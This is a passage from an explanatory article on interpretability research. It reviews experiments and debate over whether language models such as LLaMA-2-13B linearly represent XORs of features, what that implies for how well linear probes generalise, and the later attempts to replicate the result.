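In a language model, a linear probe can't always get the AND from the variables. The variables in earlier sections were exactly 0 or 1, but a property of a text can be present to different degrees. One commenter on the post gave an example in which x and y are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a means "x is above 0.5" and b means "y is above 0.5". A linear probe decodes a and b perfectly, but it can get a AND b right on at most 11/12 of inputs, or 92%, because the inputs with both true fill one corner of a square and no straight line separates that corner from the rest. Marks replied that this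 case is untypical, because he expects real activations to cluster around one average for each combination of values. Even so, measuring the variables-only baseline for a conjunction on the model's own activations is safer than assuming it is 100%.

### The disagreement behind the experiments

Rohin Shah worked on a Google DeepMind paper about contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a direction for truth without labelled examples. The method takes each text in two versions, one ending in "true" and one in "false", and subtracts each version's average activation from its activations. It then looks for a probe that gives confident and opposite answers to the two versions. In one experiment, the researchers added an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to the texts, and the method found a probe for which word was added instead of one for truth.

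Marks doubted this was possible. If a probe gives opposite answers to the two versions and its answers also depend on the irrelevant word, it has to compute the XOR of "contains *banana*" and "ends in *true*", or its negation. A linear probe can't compute either from the two variables, and the subtraction had already removed one of those variables.

Shah replied that the model does store the XOR along a separate direction. If a, b and a ⊕ b each have their own dimension, later layers can read any Boolean function of a and b linearly, and this might be useful enough that models store XORs by default. His evidence was a set of plots that the paper didn't include. He guessed that the pattern would appear elsewhere, but called this speculation and didn't claim it for arbitrary features.

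The two also disagreed about how well probes would generalize if a model had a direction for a ⊕ b. Marks argued that a probe for a, fitted only on texts where b is false, should drop to about 50% accuracy on texts where b is true. Shah expected close to 100%, because the direction for a would be stronger than the one for a ⊕ b. Marks ran his experiments to prove Shah wrong, but concluded that Shah was right about the XORs.

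### Alice, Bob and the cities

The data were 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated versions. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. This gives three variables: whether the text starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether the statement is true. Four of his examples show how two of the XORs behave:

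| Text | Alice | not | true | Alice ⊕ not | not ⊕ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice: The city of Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

He ran the texts through LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023, and recorded the layer 14 activation at the final full stop. He then fitted logistic regression probes to 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. The held-out test matters because, with 5,120 numbers in each activation and only 2,400 training texts, a probe could probably have fitted any labelling of those texts, by Cover's count.

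On the held-out texts, the probes for XORs were perfect or very nearly perfect, well above the 75% that the variables alone allow. The most striking case is Alice ⊕ not, since it is hard to see why a model would compute it. The result also held when the name was moved to the end of the text and the activation was read there, and for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed".

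The other XOR in the table, "not ⊕ true", is less surprising. It is 1 exactly when the city is in the country named, whether or not the sentence negates this. A model has to use that fact to compute whether the sentence is true, so it makes sense for the model to represent it. We could equally treat the city's location as the variable and the truth of the sentence as the XOR.

In a further experiment, Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated texts from the activation of each negated text, and did the same for the other texts with their own average. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still decode Alice ⊕ not and not ⊕ true. This test is stricter than the first because the baseline falls from 75% to 50%. A probe reaches 75% by computing a ∨ b, which needs both variables. If the layer held only the variables, the subtraction would remove b and leave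 only a, which doesn't help predict a ⊕ b when b is true half of the time.

He also tried two cross-condition tests, like those in the section on tests. A probe for truth fitted on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one fitted on statements without "not" worked much less well on negated ones. This may be because, as the table shows, a statement without "not" is true exactly when the city is in the country, so a probe fitted on such statements could detect either of the two, but in negated statements they are opposites.

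### Why strong XOR directions would break probes

The result worried Marks because probes often work on new kinds of data, and arbitrary XOR directions seemed to imply that they shouldn't. Suppose a layer stores a, b and a ⊕ b along three perpendicular directions. Each variable adds 1 along its own direction when it is true, and the XOR adds r. The four possible activations are

00: (0, 0, 0), 10: (1, 0, r), 01: (0, 1, r), 11: (1, 1, 0).

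If b is false in all of the training data, the probe is trained on only the first two activations. The best direction for separating them is their difference, (1, 0, r), which is a mixture of a and a ⊕ b. The two activations score 0 and 1 + r² along this direction, and the cut-off lies halfway between. When b is true, an input with a false scores r² and an input with a true scores 1. If r is 1, both scores are 1, which is also the cut-off, so the probe's accuracy is 50%, as Marks predicted.

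The prediction depends heavily on r, however. Whenever r is below 1, the score for "a is false" stays under the cut-off and the score for "a is true" stays above it. Without noise, the probe would still be right every time. The only cost is a smaller gap between the scores, which shrinks from 1 + r² to 1 − r². The table adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction:

| r | Share of the gap that remains | Accuracy with b false | Accuracy with b true |
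|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 99% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 99.6% | 61% |
| 1 | 0% | 99.8% | 50% |

XOR directions half as long as those of the variables would therefore do little damage, roughly as Shah had argued. But Marks was also right that weaker directions don't remove the problem entirely. If m features are constant in the training data and then all flip at once, the gap shrinks from 1 + mr² to 1 − mr². With r = 0.5, four such features are enough to reduce the probe to chance accuracy. This would fit the common observation that probes get gradually worse as new data differ more from the training data.

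The XORs would also make probes harder to interpret. One dataset for contrast-consistent search contains film reviews, each followed by a claim that it is positive or negative. Marks points out that the XOR of "contains *great*" and "contains *positive*" is probably a useful clue to whether the claim is correct. A small model could then appear to represent the answer when the probe has only combined two words. A researcher can balance the data for a few such clues, but not for every Boolean function of the words.

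### How many XORs a layer can hold

If a model stored the XOR of every two features it represents, it would also have to store XORs of those XORs. Three variables give four XORs: a ⊕ b, a ⊕ c, b ⊕ c and a ⊕ b ⊕ c. N variables and their XORs make 2ᴺ − 1 features in total, so the total roughly doubles with each new variable.

A commenter used a theorem by Forster to show that linear probes can decode every XOR of N independent variables without error only if the layer has at least 2^(N/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's layers have 5,120 dimensions, which limits N to 24. A language model surely represents more than 24 features, so the strongest form of the claim, that linear probes can decode every XOR of a model's features, can't be true. Shah guessed that models represent XORs of two features but few longer ones, which would give about N² directions instead of 2ᴺ.

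Marks found this puzzling. If Alice ⊕ not is useless but still represented, uselessness alone can't explain why the longer XORs are missing. Shah answered that by-products of other computations should become weaker as more features combine, which would explain their absence.

### The variables' directions seem to be stronger

Marks's plots support the idea that XOR directions are weaker. He sorted the directions in activation space by how much the activations vary along them, and calls directions with more variation more salient. "Not" appeared along the first direction and "Alice" along the third, but Alice ⊕ not became visible only from the sixth onwards. One commenter doubted that the difference in the plots was large enough to explain why probes generalise, and nobody in the discussion measured r.

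It also isn't obvious why variables should be more salient. Marks considered whether a model might record which features are basic and use that record to weaken the rest, but thought this was too tidy to be likely. Shah thought no record was needed, because training may give larger weights to features that reduce the error more, which would not strengthen by-products.

*Compressed Computation* replies to Marks that a penalty on large weights steers a probe away from XORs, as described in the section on baselines. The four neurons in that section show how this helps a probe generalise. When b is false, their activations are (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) if a is false and (0.15, 0.15, 0, 0) if a is true. A probe along the difference between these gives scores of 0.005 and 0.03, and the cut-off is halfway between them, at 0.0175. When b is true, the scores are 0.0075 if a is false and 0.025 if a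 is true, so the probe still classifies a correctly on these new inputs, even though another probe could decode a ⊕ b perfectly from the same four neurons.

This argument depends on the network's weights and the type of penalty. According to the study, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights can reverse the preference in some settings of the network.

### Useful computation

The simplest explanation would be that the model computes XORs because they are useful. This is plausible for "not". Negation turns true statements into false ones and the reverse, so a model might learn to combine "not" with many other features and use only some of the results. Other combinations are useful as ANDs. In an example from Marks, it is useful for a model to have a separate feature for "first name Michael and last name Jordan", and a probe could then get the XOR by subtracting this feature from the sum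 of the features for the two names.

It is much harder to find a use for the XOR of "true" and "banana". One commenter suggested that early layers compute many combinations before the model has determined what the text requires, and that later layers select the few that are needed. If so, compressing a model should make these XORs rarer, and deleting them should make the model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. Neither prediction seems to have been tested. The idea also fits XORs of single words better than Alice ⊕ true, since a model has to retrieve geographical facts before it can compute whether the statement is true.

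### Interference between features

XORs could also arise because the model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. Suppose "Alice" adds the vector v to the activation in ordinary sentences and v + δ in negated ones. The activation then contains the term (a ∧ b)δ, where a means that the sentence contains "Alice" and b means that it is negated. Because a ∧ b = (a + b − (a ⊕ b))/2, this term includes a ⊕ b along the vector −δ/2. A probe can find this XOR if δ is consistent and the noise along it is small, even though the model has not computed an XOR in any useful sense.

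The commenter who proposed this described how it could happen in a transformer. Each attention head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the words of a text, so if the same head carries both features to the final position, more attention for one leaves less for the other. Neurons that respond to both features could have a similar effect.

This explanation predicts weak XOR directions, which agrees with the plots, but the commenter acknowledged that most of the other explanations predict them too. A better test would use a small network with known features and a task that doesn't require their XORs. The networks that Adler and colleagues trained on ORs of ANDs would suit this test well if researchers probed them for XORs of variables from different clauses.

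### Many weak correlations

Marks gave the most weight to a related explanation, although none of them satisfied him. A model computes thousands of features for other purposes. Some of these may be slightly more common when a and b are both true than a or b alone would predict. Each one alone predicts a ∧ b poorly, but a probe can add up many of them.

For example, suppose a ∧ b raises each such feature by 0.1 on average, and each feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of about 1. A single feature is almost useless for predicting a ∧ b, but averaging 1,600 of them reduces the noise to 0.025, so a cut-off at 0.05 would correctly predict whether a ∧ b is true about 98% of the time.

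Marks saw a weakness in this. His probes were almost perfect, which would require either a very large number of these features or a few with hardly any noise. It isn't clear why so many features would depend on whether Alice says something negative, but hardly at all on Alice or the negation alone. Real features also share much of their noise, so averaging would help less than in the example.

### Shuffled weights and random networks

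The XORs might also arise by chance because there are so many dimensions. To test this, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices (see the section on tests). Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they could not detect whether a statement was true, and the probe for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" did not exceed 75% accuracy. Marks concluded that chance alone did not explain the XORs.

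Random networks don't always behave this way. A wide enough layer with frozen random weights makes every AND readable when few variables are true, and XORs can be read in the same way (see the section on pairwise conjunctions). In a comment on the post, Fabien Roger reported passing vectors of random 1s and −1s through ten random ReLU networks, each of which added its output to its input. A probe could decode XORs when the vector consisted of many copies of a shorter one, but not when every entry was a separate variable.

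These results probably differ because of the number of variables relative to the width of the layer. A vector of 100 separate variables has 4,950 pairwise XORs, all uncorrelated, and a layer of 100 dimensions can capture at most 2% of their total variance. If the vector is ten copies of ten variables, there are only 45 XORs to fit into the same 100 dimensions. Sparse inputs also help, because fewer other variables are active at once to obscure the pair's XOR. A language model's activation also reflects the city, the country and the rest of the wording, so in a shuffled model the interaction between "Alice" and "not" may be too weak to find.

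The control is therefore good evidence that training made these XORs easier to decode, but it doesn't show that the model computes them for a purpose. Interference and weak correlations would also disappear with shuffled weights, since both depend on features that training created. Another commenter objected that training favours general representations, from which many predictions can be read with little further work, and that a random network wouldn't be expected to have them. On this view, XORs should be harder to decode in earlier layers, which would be easy to check.

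### A flaw in the data splits

Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%, and commenters asked how a probe could do worse than guessing. Marks traced this to how he split a small, balanced dataset. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If the training set contains all five true ones and three false ones, a probe may learn that "India" means "true". The two left for testing are both false, so the probe would get both wrong.

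The negated versions probably add to the problem. If he split the original and negated statements independently into training and test sets, about 80% of the test statements have a counterpart in the training set with the same city, country and speaker. Only one of the two contains "not", so they have opposite values for Alice ⊕ not, and a probe that memorised cities would get the test statement wrong. This can't have inflated the trained model's result for Alice ⊕ not, but it may have lowered the shuffled model's score. For not ⊕ true, the two versions have the same value, so memorising would help the probe.

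Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 texts. Each was a passage generated at random by a LLaMA model, followed by a likely or an unlikely next word, then "true" or "false", and then "banana" or "shed". This time no probe scored far below 50%. But the probe for "true" itself did badly, apparently in the shuffled model, perhaps because he read the activation one word later. When a probe can't find one of the variables, its failure to find the XOR is weak evidence that the XOR isn't there. Marks saw the rerun mainly as a check on the data splits. He thought a proper test would need features that don't depend on single words and that a probe can clearly detect in both models.

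### Attempts to repeat the result

One researcher got a different result from a similar experiment on an unnamed internal model. The texts were 100,000 Amazon product reviews, each with a name in front, and the XOR combined the name with whether the review was positive. Probes decoded each variable with over 90% accuracy, but the XOR with at most 75%, depending on the layer. A probe could reach 75% using the two variables alone. The researcher described the finding as low-confidence, and the discussion contains no follow-up.

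The texts might explain the difference, since reviews are longer and more varied than one-line statements about cities. Another commenter had predicted that models would combine their most prominent features with many others, but less prominent ones with only a few. Whether a sentence is false may be very prominent in a set of short factual claims. The tone of a review might not be, even though probes could detect it well.

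Pythia-70m is a very small language model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. Probes for an XOR in this model beat the 75% baseline only in the last layer, and only at training step 16,000. This is weak support at best, because with several layers and many saved copies to choose from, one combination could beat the baseline by luck, and the comment doesn't give the margin.

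### Newer models

LLaMA-2-13B is three years old, and a brief search found no study that repeats these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. It also found no study that changes an XOR or conjunction direction in one of these newer models and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. The test of "yellow xor a circle" in *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* would have come close to doing this, but it has no published results.

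The closest recent work is *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), which compares directions for personas based on Carl Jung's psychological types. It approximates the direction for a persona that combines two types by a weighted sum of the directions for each type alone, choosing the weights that fit best. If a layer only added the two types together, the sum would match the combined persona's direction exactly. Any remainder would indicate an interaction, like the vector δ above, or noise in the estimates.

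Combined directions were closer to their own two parts than unrelated combined directions were, but in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B those parts left a substantial remainder. The remainder was smaller in Gemma-3-4B, but so was the remainder for unrelated directions, so this model doesn't necessarily combine types more neatly. Also, a combined persona has no truth value, unlike a Boolean AND, and the comparison covers only the directions' geometry, not what the remainder does.

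Saurez and colleagues' 2026 theory doesn't fill the gap either. It applies to features that a later part of the model reads linearly, and nobody has established that any part of a model reads Alice ⊕ not. Their experiments used single classes such as countries, animals and emotions. They took the direction for France from the model's activation on the word "France", but no single word means "exactly one of Alice and *not*".

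Marks uses "linearly represents" to mean only that a probe is accurate, and says he would normally also require the model to use the direction. He didn't intervene on any XOR. An intervention needs a behaviour that depends on the XOR, and ordinary text provides none for Alice ⊕ not. A researcher could create one by asking the model to answer "yes" if exactly one of the two is true. It would then be useful to compare a direction already found on texts without this instruction with one fitted on texts that include it. If swapping the first direction changed the answers as predicted, the model would be using an XOR that was there before the task required it.
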